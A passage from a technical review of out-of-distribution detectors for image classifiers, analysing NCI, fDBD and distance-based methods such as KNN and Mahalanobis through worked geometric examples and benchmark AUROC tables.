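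2. For a new image, compute the feature h and find the predicted class c, the one with the largest logit.
3. Compute the proximity score, pScore = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) |w_c|.
4. Add the length term to get the final score, pScore + α|h|_1, where |h|_1 (the L1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of h, and α is a small constant.
5. Accept the image as familiar if the score reaches a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

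The open-source library pytorch-ood implements these steps in a few lines. Its version reverses the sign, so that a high score marks an outlier, and sets α to zero by default (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nci*). The default therefore computes only pScore, which does considerably worse than the full detector on ImageNet.

The length of the centred feature cancels out of pScore, which becomes

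pScore = w_c·(h − μ_G) / |h − μ_G|

The numerator is the logit of class c at h minus its logit at the global mean, so pScore measures how much the logit rises per unit of distance from the global mean. A long feature can have a large logit, but its pScore is high only if the logit rises a lot relative to the feature's distance from that mean.

The earlier example of three collapsed classes shows how the two terms interact. The global mean is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), the first class has the weight vector (2, −1, −1), and all biases are zero. The table uses α = 0.1.

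| Feature | Description | Cosine | pScore | Sum of entries | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | typical familiar feature | 1.00 | 2.45 | 5.0 | 2.95 |
| (6, 2, 2) | the same, twice as strong | 0.75 | 1.84 | 10.0 | 2.84 |
| (2.1, 0.7, 0.7) | the same, 30% weaker | 0.80 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 2.30 |
| (1.8, 1.6, 1.6) | close to the global mean | 1.00 | 2.45 | 5.0 | 2.95 |

After centring, making a feature either stronger or weaker increases the angle. On pScore alone, the unusually strong feature ranks slightly below the weak one. The length term reverses that order, which is correct if strong responses usually come from familiar images and weak ones from outliers.

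Neither term detects the last feature, because its direction is perfect and its entries have the same sum as those of the typical feature. The length term has this weakness in general when features have no negative entries, because the sum of the entries of μ_G then equals the average sum over all training features. The length term penalises features near zero, so it misses those near the global mean. Softmax confidence would separate these two features easily, giving the typical one 99.5% and the last one 47.7%.

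### Cones and the length of the weight vector

Without the length term, a threshold τ accepts a feature of predicted class c when

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) ≥ τ/|w_c|

The accepted features form a cone with its apex at the global mean and its axis along w_c, excluding any part that lies in another class's decision region. The cone extends to infinity because pScore does not depend on distance from the apex.

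Longer weight vectors get wider cones. With τ = 0.6, the cone reaches 53 degrees from the axis for a weight vector of length 1 and 60 degrees for one of length 1.2. If a class's weight vector is shorter than τ, the cone is empty and the detector rejects every image that the network assigns to that class.

Liu and Qin justify the wider cones by the shape of the decision regions. If the biases are equal after centring, the network chooses class c over class j when |w_c| cos θ_c is larger than |w_j| cos θ_j, where θ_c and θ_j are the angles between the feature and the two weight vectors. The class with the longer vector can be chosen even when the feature is closer in angle to the other vector. Its region is therefore larger, and its familiar features may spread over a wider range of angles. Under full collapse, all weight vectors have the same length, so pScore ranks images exactly as the cosine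 does.

With the length term included, the condition becomes

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) ≥ (τ − α|h|_1)/|w_c|

so stronger features can pass at wider angles. Suppose that |w_c| = 1, τ = 1.5 and α = 0.001. A feature whose entries sum to 600 needs a cosine of 0.9, one with a sum of 900 needs 0.6, and one with a sum of 1,200 needs only 0.3. Liu and Qin describe the length term as a filter against outliers near the origin, but because it is added to pScore, it also makes the detector more lenient towards long features. An outlier like point B in the earlier three-point example, which was long and 45 degrees off its axis, can pass if α is large enough.

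### Choosing α, and the cost

Users normally have no sample of the outliers they will encounter, so Liu and Qin use a validation set to choose α from 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows their procedure to tune NCI and several other detectors. It mixes training images with noise images, whose pixels are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and selects the α that best separates the two.

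Noise is a crude substitute for real outliers. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant shares edges, textures and colours with the training images, but random pixels share almost nothing with them, so the weight that works best on noise may not work best on real outliers. *Vendi Novelty Scores* acknowledges this limitation for its own detector, which it tunes in the same way.

For ImageNet the procedure gave α = 10⁻³. Liu and Qin varied this value on a ResNet-50 and found little effect on the average AUROC, which was 88.27 at 0.6 × 10⁻³, 88.59 at 10⁻³ and 88.23 at 1.4 × 10⁻³. But the candidate values are a factor of ten apart, so this test does not show what happens if the noise images lead to the wrong candidate.

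NCI needs very little extra memory or computation. For a ResNet-50, it stores the 2,048 entries of μ_G in addition to the network. The extra computation per image is proportional to the number of feature dimensions and does not depend on the number of classes or training images, because the network has already computed the logits. Liu and Qin measured 6.84 milliseconds per ImageNet image for NCI and 6.85 for softmax confidence, a negligible difference.

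### Distance, cosine or pScore

By the theorem, centred training features approach λw_c, so the distance to that point could serve as an outlier score. Liu and Qin tried this on the ImageNet ResNet-50. They estimated λ for each class as |μ_c − μ_G|/|w_c| and scored each input by the Euclidean distance between its centred feature and λw_c. They compared this score with the plain cosine and with pScore, all without the length term.

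| Outliers | Euclidean distance | Cosine | pScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 54.69 | 65.82 | 66.81 |
| NINCO | 70.20 | 79.92 | 80.20 |
| iNaturalist | 85.78 | 90.43 | 92.67 |
| Textures | 87.07 | 91.36 | 91.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 78.46 | 89.00 | 90.51 |

Using cosine instead of distance gained 4 to 11 points, and on SSB-hard the distance score did little better than chance. Liu and Qin attribute distance's weaker performance to the difficulty of estimating λ accurately in a network that has not fully collapsed.

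Variation in feature length is another likely cause, and a better estimate of λ would not remove it. Suppose λw_c equals the centred class mean m, so that w_c and m point in the same direction. A familiar feature with centred part 2.5m also points in that direction but lies 1.5|m| from the target. An outlier of length |m| at a right angle to m lies only 1.41|m| away, so the distance ranks the outlier as more familiar, while the cosine ranks the two correctly. Müller and Hein found large differences in feature length within single ImageNet classes, so such errors could be common.

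Replacing cosine with pScore raised AUROC much less, by 0.3 points on NINCO to 2.2 on iNaturalist. Liu and Qin infer that familiar features are less compact in classes with longer weight vectors, as the cone argument predicts. But the gain would also appear if the network tended to assign outliers to classes with short weight vectors, since pScore gives every image in those classes a lower score. Comparing AUROC values does not distinguish the two explanations, but measuring the angles of familiar images in each class would.

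### What the length term adds

On the same ImageNet network, the length term raised AUROC on all five outlier sets.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations alone | 68.80 | 68.28 | 90.86 | 88.16 | 78.47 | 78.91 |
| pScore alone | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 90.51 | 84.41 |
| NCI (both) | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 | 96.63 | 92.98 | 88.78 |

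Liu and Qin print the last average as 88.56, but their five values average 88.78. With either figure, the combination scores more than four points above pScore and almost ten above the sum of activations. The two signals evidently miss different outliers. On SSB-hard, the combination scores higher than softmax confidence (72.09), although each signal alone scores lower.

Liu and Qin attribute the gain to how loosely ImageNet features cluster around their weight vectors. Because of this, the angle alone leaves many pairs in the wrong order, and length can correct some of them. The toy example suggests, more specifically, that a familiar image with an unusually strong response has a wider angle after centring, and the length term compensates. This would matter more on ImageNet if feature strength varies more there.

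Their theoretical case for length is less convincing. They argue that familiar features have to move away from the origin to form a simplex ETF, whereas outliers' features don't have to. But a simplex ETF can be any size, and in the unconstrained-features model weight decay sets the size. Dietterich and Guyer's finding that unfamiliar objects activate fewer units is a better reason to expect outliers to have a lower sum of activations.

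It may also help explain why the L1 norm did better than other measures of length. Liu and Qin tried two alternatives, the Euclidean length (L2) and the largest single entry (L∞), each at the best of the four values of α. On SSB-hard, AUROC was 73.90 with L1, 69.12 with L2, and 66.81 with either L∞ or no length term. L1 was also best on the other four sets. Four units with an activation of 1 have the same Euclidean length as one unit with an activation of 2, but twice the L1 norm, so L1 responds more to the number of active units.

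The comparison is slightly unfair to the other norms, though, because it uses the same four values of α for all of them. In 2,048 dimensions the L1 norm can be up to 45 times the Euclidean norm and up to 2,048 times the largest absolute entry, so the same α gives the other norms less influence. A larger α might have suited them better.

On CIFAR-10, the length term made almost no difference. The average over six outlier sets was 90.47 without it and 90.46 with it, and no single set changed by more than 0.01. Liu and Qin say that the L1 norm is poor at identifying outliers in this ResNet-18, so validation selects a low α, which effectively removes the term. But they used an α of 10⁻², which is the second largest of the four candidates and ten times the ImageNet value.

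The effect of α also depends on the size of the activations, so a value of 10⁻² could have been too small to matter. FPR95 changed by less than 0.1 points on every set, which suggests that the length term changed the ranking of very few images. The experiment shows that length was unnecessary for this level of performance, but not how much a heavier length term would have helped or harmed it.

### Comparison with ASH and Scale

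Unlike NCI, ASH and Scale modify the feature and then compute their scores from the logits. ASH sorts the entries of h, enlarges the largest ones and sets the rest to zero. Scale sorts them only to compute a scaling factor for the whole feature. Both then apply the energy score, log Σ exp(logit), which is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. They need no training data, whereas NCI does, but sorting adds a little time. Liu and Qin measured about 7.0 milliseconds per ImageNet image for each method, compared with 6.84 for NCI.

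The table gives Liu and Qin's AUROC values, with the NCI average for ImageNet recalculated from its five sets.

| Network and training data | Outliers | Softmax confidence | ASH | Scale | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SSB-hard | 72.09 | 72.89 | 77.34 | 73.90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 88.41 | 97.07 | 98.02 | 96.95 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | average of five sets | 81.55 | 88.71 | 90.28 | 88.78 |
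| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.19 | 74.11 | 80.57 | 87.92 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.46 | 73.46 | 86.06 | 90.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | average of six sets | 89.83 | 77.41 | 86.01 | 90.46 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | average of six sets | 90.02 | 92.50 | 93.62 | 94.49 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | average of six sets | 73.14 | 79.08 | 80.08 | 83.26 |

Scale beats NCI on every ImageNet outlier set, and ASH matches NCI. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Scale and ASH both score below softmax confidence, ASH by more than 12 points, while NCI scores slightly above it. Two detectors that model the stored training features score higher than NCI there. NCI is more consistent, doing reasonably well on both benchmarks, whereas its strongest rivals on one do much worse on the other.

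The drop probably occurs because ASH and Scale depend heavily on activation strength. Liu and Qin point out that both methods account for distance from the origin through the logits but make little use of how features cluster around their classes. If familiar images and outliers activate the network about equally strongly, enlarging the activations adds no useful information and may hide what the logits already contained. This problem affects NCI less because its main term does not depend on activation strength.

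On a DenseNet trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, ASH and Scale both beat softmax confidence and Scale came within a point of NCI, so the dataset is not the cause. NCI is consistent, but its advantage over softmax confidence, the simplest baseline, can be small. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its average was only 0.6 points higher, and it did worse on two of the six outlier sets, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it had the highest average of the four scores, but against the similar images of CIFAR-10 it scored 69.84, compared with 74.11 for softmax confidence.

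### NCI in later comparisons

Liu and Qin also report good results on two transformers, but their table gives the same AUROC for two different outlier sets in several rows, and some averages do not match the values in their rows. *Vendi Novelty Scores*, which later retested NCI alongside ten other existing detectors on OpenOOD's benchmarks, is a safer guide. It used ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR, and a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, for ImageNet. The table lists average AUROC from these later tests, with the ViT-B/16 also shown separately.

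| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, three networks | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.83 | 78.60 | 81.69 | 81.03 |
| ASH | 77.42 | 79.78 | 62.10 | 52.21 |
| Scale | 85.11 | 81.28 | 76.71 | 68.58 |
| GEN | 90.30 | 80.23 | 85.37 | 85.33 |
| NCI | 90.43 | 81.56 | 84.98 | 82.72 |
| VNS | 93.13 | 82.29 | 88.51 | 87.48 |

The CIFAR-10 result for NCI closely matches the original. The transformer results are further evidence against ASH and Scale, since ASH did little better than guessing on the ViT. *Vendi Novelty Scores* suggests that this is because scaling relies on familiar images having higher average activations than outliers, which need not be true of transformers.

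GEN's results cast doubt on the claim that NCI is unusually consistent. GEN is an entropy-like score computed only from the softmax probabilities of the top few classes, so it doesn't need features or a stored mean. It is within 0.4 points of NCI on CIFAR-10 and on the ImageNet average, 1.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points ahead on the ViT. It also takes the same time per image. A well-designed score on the output probabilities can therefore be about as consistent as NCI, although the 2025 paper might suggest that consistency comes from using the angle to the weight vector.

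VNS, the detector from *Vendi Novelty Scores*, beats both on every benchmark in the table. It measures how much a new feature would add to the diversity of a class's training features. For large classes, this depends mainly on the squared cosine between the new feature and the direction along which that class's features are strongest. VNS is therefore also an angle score, but it takes its reference directions from the training features and combines several likely classes, weighted by their probabilities. On the ResNet-50, using only the best-matching class without this weighting lowered AUROC from 89.26 to 84.98. Using a single predicted class may lower NCI's accuracy in the same way, but the comparison doesn't include a version of NCI that combines classes.

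Scaling methods have also improved. *Catalyst* (2026) reports an average FPR95 that is lower than NCI's by 33% in relative terms on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and by 43% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The CIFAR-10 version combines Catalyst with ReAct, an older method that caps unusually large activations. These comparisons use NCI's published results rather than a new run, so differences in set-up could account for part of the gap. Still, they suggest that the poor results of ASH and Scale on CIFAR-10 are specific to those two methods rather than a problem with scaling in general.

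NCI did moderately well in a broader benchmark, in which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores by how often each was statistically tied with the best. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, the energy score and the plain cosine with the weight vectors were among the scores most often tied for best under all three training methods, and NCI was in the next group. The researchers tuned settings such as α on familiar images only, without noise images, which may have affected NCI's position. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measure how poorly a low-dimensional model of the training features reproduces the new feature.

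Weak alignment may explain the transformer result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch between class means and weight vectors, where 0 is perfect agreement, and found averages of 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the fine-tuned transformers. If a class's weight vector does not point towards that class's features, a small angle to the vector no longer indicates a familiar image.

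Within the VGG-13 networks, however, NCI tended to be competitive when the means and weights were less well aligned, while the plain cosine did best when they were closely aligned. Even the worst-aligned of these networks were well aligned compared with the transformers, which may explain this seemingly odd result for a detector derived from that alignment. In such networks, NCI's other ingredients, such as the length term, may help most when the angle is slightly less reliable.

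## fDBD: distance to the decision boundaries, and how it relates to the angle

Liu and Qin's other detector, fDBD (fast Decision Boundary based Detector), measures how far a feature would have to move before the network changed its prediction. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) reason that a classifier is more decisive about familiar images, so the features of those images should lie further from the decision boundaries than the features of outliers. fDBD uses the weight vectors of all classes, while pScore, NCI's main term, uses only that of the predicted class. Under exact neural collapse, the two scores rank images identically.

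### Distance to another class

Suppose the network assigns the feature h to class ŷ. For any other class c, Liu and Qin define the distance to c as the length of the shortest move that takes h into the decision region of c:

D(h, c) = inf |h − h'| over all features h' in the decision region of c

They describe these regions as non-convex in general and give this as the reason the distance is hard to compute, but each region is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex. The distance is hard to compute because it has no closed formula. The nearest point of a region may lie on a flat side or on an edge where several sides meet, and finding it means solving an optimisation problem with C − 1 constraints. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, restate the definition without the claim about convexity.

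To avoid the optimisation, fDBD keeps only one of the constraints. Class c must at least beat ŷ, so its region lies inside the half-space where its logit is larger than that of ŷ. The distance to a larger set can never be greater, which gives a lower bound:

d(h, c) = |(w_ŷ − w_c)·h + b_ŷ − b_c| / |w_ŷ − w_c| ≤ D(h, c)

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator converts that gap into a distance.

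The bound is exact for the class whose boundary with ŷ is nearest to h. Let p be the point on that boundary closest to h. The boundaries between ŷ and the remaining classes are at least as far away, so the straight path from h to p crosses none of them. At p, the nearest class therefore ties with ŷ and no other class scores higher, so p lies on the edge of the nearest class's region. For a more distant class, the bound is smaller than the true distance if a third class has a higher logit at the corresponding point.

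Both cases occur in the earlier three-class example. For A, the typical familiar feature at (3, 0.3), the bounds for the other two classes are 2.45 and 2.75, and both are exact. For B, the long, off-axis outlier at (8, 8), the bounds are 2.93 and 10.93. The second bound is about 3% too low, because the second class scores highest at the point where the first and third tie. The nearest point of the third class's region is its tip, at the origin, which is 11.31 away.

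Liu and Qin found similarly small errors in a real network. They compared the bound with an iterative search that adjusts a feature until the network assigns it to the target class. Any feature found this way is at least as far away as the nearest one, so the true distance lies between the two estimates, which differed by less than 1.5%. The search took 992 milliseconds per image and class. The CIFAR-10 network took 0.53 milliseconds per image whether or not it also computed the bound, because the network already computes the logits and the denominators depend only on the weights.

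*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) builds on the same framework but searches for altered inputs or features that cross into the target class, which it presents as a more precise measure than a fast approximation. The approximation's errors are below 1.5%, so a more precise distance in feature space would improve little on it. Searching over images could help more, because the distance then also depends on how the earlier layers respond.

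### Why fDBD divides by distance from the global mean

Familiar features did lie further from the boundaries on average, but there was a large overlap with outliers. When Liu and Qin grouped images by their distance from the global mean, they found that boundary distance grew with distance from the mean for both kinds of image. An outlier far from the mean could therefore look as familiar as an ordinary image closer to it. Within each group, the two were much easier to separate. The score therefore divides one distance by the other:

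fDBD = (average of d(h, c) over all classes c ≠ ŷ) / |h − μ_G|

In the three-class example, the average distance to the decision boundaries is 2.60 for A and 6.93 for B, which wrongly makes B, the outlier, look more familiar. Dividing by their distances from the mean, 3.01 and 11.31, gives 0.862 for A and 0.612 for B, which reverses the order.

Liu and Qin tested each part of the score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SUN and Places are scene datasets, and all values are AUROC.

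| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average boundary distance | 90.51 | 85.55 | 83.05 | 86.79 |
| Distance from the global mean | 47.84 | 58.59 | 58.95 | 41.92 |
| fDBD (first divided by second) | 93.67 | 86.97 | 84.27 | 92.12 |

The division helps on all four sets, although the divisor is a poor detector by itself. The gain is largest, at 5.3 points, on Textures, where outliers tend to lie further from the mean than familiar images do. On SUN and Places, familiar images tend to lie further out, so the division discards some useful evidence, and the gains are only 1.4 and 1.2 points.

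fDBD averaged 89.3 over the four sets, compared with 82.0 for softmax confidence and 86.2 for the energy score. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Textures and two collections of scenes, fDBD averaged 94.2, softmax confidence 90.1 and the energy score 91.8. When Liu and Qin replaced the familiar test images with mildly corrupted versions, fDBD's average fell to 91.9, and to 90.9 at the next level of corruption.

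### The Gaussian-mixture analysis

Liu and Qin support the division with a simplified model. Each class's features follow a normal distribution around the class mean, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The class means form a simplex ETF centred on the global mean, and each feature belongs to the class whose mean it matches best. Features within 2σ of a class mean count as familiar, and all others as outliers. Liu and Qin also assume that each familiar zone fits inside its class's decision region.

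They prove two propositions about the distance to the nearest boundary:

1. Averaged over all features at distance r from the global mean, the boundary distance increases with r.
2. Among features at the same distance r, with r between σ and 5σ, familiar features are further from the boundary on average than outliers.

The first proposition holds because every boundary in the model passes through the global mean, so doubling a centred feature doubles its distance to each boundary. The second holds because the distance to a boundary keeps shrinking along an arc from a class mean to that boundary. At a fixed distance from the global mean, a feature is closer to a class mean exactly when its angle to that mean is smaller, so the second proposition is effectively about angles.

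The model does not show that real outliers have large angles, because it defines outliers as features away from the class means. Its definition of familiar features also fails in high dimensions. The average squared distance of a feature from its class mean is σ² times the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, nearly every familiar feature would lie about 22.6σ from its class mean and count as an outlier. Even in the nine dimensions that ten ETF weight vectors span, only about 9% of a class would fall within 2σ. The propositions describe the geometry of cones well but are weak evidence about where the features of familiar or outlier images fall.

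If distance from the mean has the same distribution for familiar images and outliers, comparing boundary distances at equal distances from the mean is, on average, at least as informative as comparing them without accounting for that distance. However, dividing boundary distance by distance from the mean is equivalent to this comparison only if the two are proportional, as they are in the model.

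### From boundary distance to angle

Under exact collapse, fDBD is a multiple of the cosine. This follows in a few lines from Liu and Qin's formula, though the derivation below is not theirs.

Assume that the weight vectors form an ETF with common length r and that b_c + w_c·μ_G is the same for every class. Write u = h − μ_G. The biases then cancel:

d(h, c) = (w_ŷ − w_c)·u / |w_ŷ − w_c|

All pairs of ETF vectors are equally far apart, with |w_ŷ − w_c| = r√(2C/(C − 1)). The vectors also sum to zero, so those of the other classes add up to −w_ŷ, and

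Σ (w_ŷ − w_c)·u = (C − 1) w_ŷ·u + w_ŷ·u = C w_ŷ·u

with the sum over all classes c other than ŷ. Dividing by C − 1 and by the common distance between the vectors gives

average distance = √(C/(2(C − 1))) · w_ŷ·u / r

This is a constant times w_ŷ·u, the largest logit computed from the centred feature. Since w_ŷ·u = r|u| cos θ, dividing by |u| leaves

fDBD = √(C/(2(C − 1))) · cos θ

The constant is 0.866 for three classes, 0.745 for ten and 0.707 for a thousand. Multiplying the cosines of A and B, 0.995 and 0.707, by 0.866 gives 0.862 and 0.612, which match the direct calculation. In this case pScore equals r cos θ, so fDBD, pScore and the plain cosine all have the same AUROC and FPR95. The derivation holds for any features, so it covers outliers as well as familiar inputs.

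Liu and Qin's ImageNet results fit the first half of the derivation, even though the network had not fully collapsed. If the undivided average distance is nearly proportional to the largest logit, it should perform much like the energy score, which is usually close to that logit. The AUROCs of the average distance and the energy score differed by no more than 0.8 points on all four outlier sets.

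The result also means that fDBD, like the cosine, can miss a short outlier in an almost perfect direction. Point C in the three-class example is such an outlier, and it scores 0.865, slightly more than A. NCI has a length term to catch these outliers, but fDBD does not.

### Nearest, average or farthest boundary

Liu and Qin tested whether all the boundaries are necessary by averaging only the k smallest distances for each image. Detection improved as k increased on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which supports averaging all the distances.

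The geometry suggests a reason. Take ten classes with ETF weight vectors and two features, each 30 degrees from the weight vector of its predicted class. One tilts towards another class's weight vector, as the feature of a dog that looks a little like a cat might. The other tilts out of the space of the weight vectors, as an outlier's might. Their distances to the boundaries, divided by distance from the global mean, are:

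| Direction of tilt | Nearest boundary | Average | Farthest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards another weight vector | 0.312 | 0.645 | 0.687 |
| Out of the weight vectors' space | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.645 |

The ambiguous dog looks much less familiar than the outlier when measured by distance to the nearest boundary. The two look about equally familiar by average distance, and the dog looks more familiar only by distance to the farthest boundary.

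ORA, the detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024), uses the farthest boundary. For each boundary, it finds the point p on the boundary closest to h, measures the angle β between h and p as seen from the global mean, and takes the largest of these angles as the score. The paper tests this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. The average FPR95 was 79.2% with the smallest angle, 32.8% with the mean angle and 25.0% with the largest.

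Demirel and colleagues explain ORA's advantage over fDBD differently. By the law of sines,

d(h, c) / |h − μ_G| = sin β / sin α

where α is the angle at p. They argue that sin α barely differs between familiar images and outliers, so that it only adds noise to fDBD. Their own ablation does not support this as the main cause. The version of ORA with the mean angle also leaves out sin α, yet its FPR95 was 32.76%, compared with 32.78% for fDBD on the same network. Almost the whole improvement came from using the largest angle instead of the mean. If a boundary passes through the global mean, α is a right angle and sin α is 1, so removing it changes nothing.

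### Why fDBD and pScore differ in real networks

Without exact collapse, fDBD is the average over the other classes c of

cos(w_ŷ − w_c, u) + δ_c / (|w_ŷ − w_c| |u|)

where δ_c is the logit of ŷ minus the logit of c at the global mean. pScore is |w_ŷ| cos(w_ŷ, u). The two can rank images differently for several reasons.

Unequal weight lengths affect pScore more than fDBD. Suppose all weight vectors are perpendicular, which is nearly true of an ETF with a thousand classes, and one is 20% longer than the rest. For a feature along that vector, the extra length raises pScore by 20% but fDBD by only about 9%, because it also increases fDBD's denominator, |w_ŷ − w_c|.

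Unequal angles between weight vectors affect fDBD but not the feature's angle to w_ŷ. A feature exactly along w_ŷ has a normalised distance of 0.707 to the boundary with a class whose weight vector is perpendicular to w_ŷ, but only 0.342 if the two vectors are 40 degrees apart. If 100 of the 999 other classes were 40 degrees away and the rest were perpendicular, fDBD would fall from 0.707 to 0.671. Familiar images from a group of similar classes can therefore score lower even when their features align perfectly with w_ŷ.

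Biases also affect only fDBD, and their influence grows as a feature approaches the global mean. If the first class in the three-class example had a bias of 0.1, A would score 0.88 and a feature at (0.02, 0) would score 3.75. Few real outliers appear to lie so close to the mean. In Liu and Qin's ImageNet ablation, the region around the mean that contained the closest 5% of familiar images contained only 0.4% to 3.1% of the outliers, depending on the outlier set.

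fDBD is more robust than pScore to shifts shared by all the weight vectors. Adding the same vector to every weight vector changes all of an input's logits by the same amount, so it leaves the predictions and fDBD unchanged but can change pScore. Zhao and colleagues' analysis suggests that AdamW can leave such a shared component in the weights. Subtracting the average weight vector before computing pScore would make pScore unaffected by these shifts too.

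In the NCI paper, Liu and Qin tested both scores on the same networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

| Training data | Outliers | fDBD | pScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 87.45 | 90.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 91.09 | 90.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | average of six sets | 89.36 | 90.47 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | 70.66 | 66.81 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 82.60 | 80.20 |
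| ImageNet | average of five sets | 86.05 | 84.41 |

The averages differ by less than two points, but the gap on a single dataset can be much larger. Against SVHN, FPR95 was 57.0% for fDBD and 28.9% for pScore. Results also depend on the training run: fDBD had an AUROC of 96.07 against SVHN on the ResNet-18 that Liu and Qin trained for the fDBD paper. Adding the length term takes NCI's ImageNet average above fDBD's, to 88.78.

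Demirel and colleagues compared fDBD with the full NCI score on nine other ImageNet networks, including several transformers, and fDBD had the lower FPR95 on eight. The gap was largest on the contrastive ResNet-50, where FPR95 was 32.8% for fDBD and 96.0% for NCI. The largest logit also failed there, at 97.6%, so feature length was probably misleading in this network, and NCI's length term may have overwhelmed its angle term.

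Feature length can still affect fDBD through the global mean and the biases. If both were zero, rescaling a feature would not change its fDBD score. With a nonzero mean, rescaling changes the centred feature's direction, and therefore its angles. Rescaling the features with Scale raised fDBD's average AUROC on Liu and Qin's ImageNet ResNet-50 from 89.3 to 95.6. The energy score with Scale reached 95.7, so fDBD no longer had an advantage.

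The benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that how well fDBD works depends on the network. On VGG-13, it was among the leading scores for outliers at medium and large distances from the training data, while the energy score and the largest logit led for the closest ones. Like NCI, it tended to be competitive when class means and weight vectors were less well aligned. This may be partly because fDBD ignores a component shared by all weight vectors. But on fine-tuned vision transformers, where alignment was far weaker, fDBD was not among the leading scores.

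## Weight vectors compared with distances to stored training features

NCI and fDBD get their reference directions from the last layer, so they need almost nothing from the training data except the global mean. Other detectors store information about the training features and measure how far a new feature lies from them. This takes memory and time, but most of these detectors don't depend on the weight vectors pointing towards the classes.

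### Mahalanobis distance, KNN and ViM

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector in 2018. It treats the features of each class as a normal distribution around the class mean μ_c, with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to the spread in each direction:

M(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.04 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10. Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's 2025 version, divides every feature by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to each new feature.

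KNN, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, assumes no particular shape for the classes. It scales the training features to unit length and stores them all. The score of a new input is the distance from its normalised feature to the k-th nearest stored one.

ViM, by Haoqi Wang and colleagues (2022), relies on training features varying mostly within a subspace. It moves the origin to a point o where the logits are approximately zero and finds the d directions along which the shifted training features are strongest. The residual r is the part of h − o that lies outside the space of those directions. ViM weighs the length of the residual against the logits:

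ViM = α|r| − log Σ exp(logit)

The factor α is the average largest logit on familiar data divided by the average residual length, which puts the two terms on the same scale. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that the resulting score ranks inputs exactly as the softmax probability of an extra class with logit α|r| would. A high score indicates an outlier.

The detectors differ greatly in how much they store. These are rough counts for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

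| Detector | Stored besides the network | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| NCI | global mean | 2,048 |
| ViM | directions of the main subspace, origin, α | up to 4.2 million |
| Mahalanobis | class means, inverse covariance | 6.2 million |
| KNN | all normalised training features | 2.6 billion |

### When distance and angle agree

Write u = h − μ_G for the centred feature and m_c = λw_c for the point where the centred features of class c gather under neural collapse. The squared distance between the two is

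|u − m_c|² = |u|² + |m_c|² − 2|u||m_c| cos θ

If all features have the same length, and all the points m_c do too, distance depends only on the cosine, so the two rank inputs identically. They can disagree when feature lengths vary. At a fixed angle θ below 90 degrees, a feature is closest to m_c when its length is |m_c| cos θ, which shrinks as θ grows. A feature at a large angle to m_c therefore looks more familiar if it is also short, which is unhelpful because outliers have short features in many networks.

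KNN and Mahalanobis++ avoid this problem by scaling every feature to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so KNN ranks inputs by the k-th largest cosine between the new feature and the training features. If every class has collapsed to a point and has at least k training images, this cosine equals the cosine with the nearest class mean, which is the CTM score. Mahalanobis++ gives the same ranking if the normalised features spread equally in all directions around their class means and those means are equally long.

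So KNN and Mahalanobis++ are also angle scores, but they take their reference directions from the training features and measure angles from the origin, whereas NCI measures them from the global mean. In the earlier example of three collapsed classes, the feature (1.8, 1.6, 1.6) lies close to the global mean and has a centred cosine of 1 with its class weight vector, so NCI fails to detect it. Its raw cosine with the class mean (3, 1, 1) is 0.90, which gives a KNN distance of 0.45, compared with 0 for a typical feature. The feature (6, 2, 2), which is twice a typical feature, has a KNN distance of 0 but a centred cosine of only 0.75.

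### The quadratic term that logits lack

Expanding the Mahalanobis distance shows how it relates to the logits:

−½ (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h

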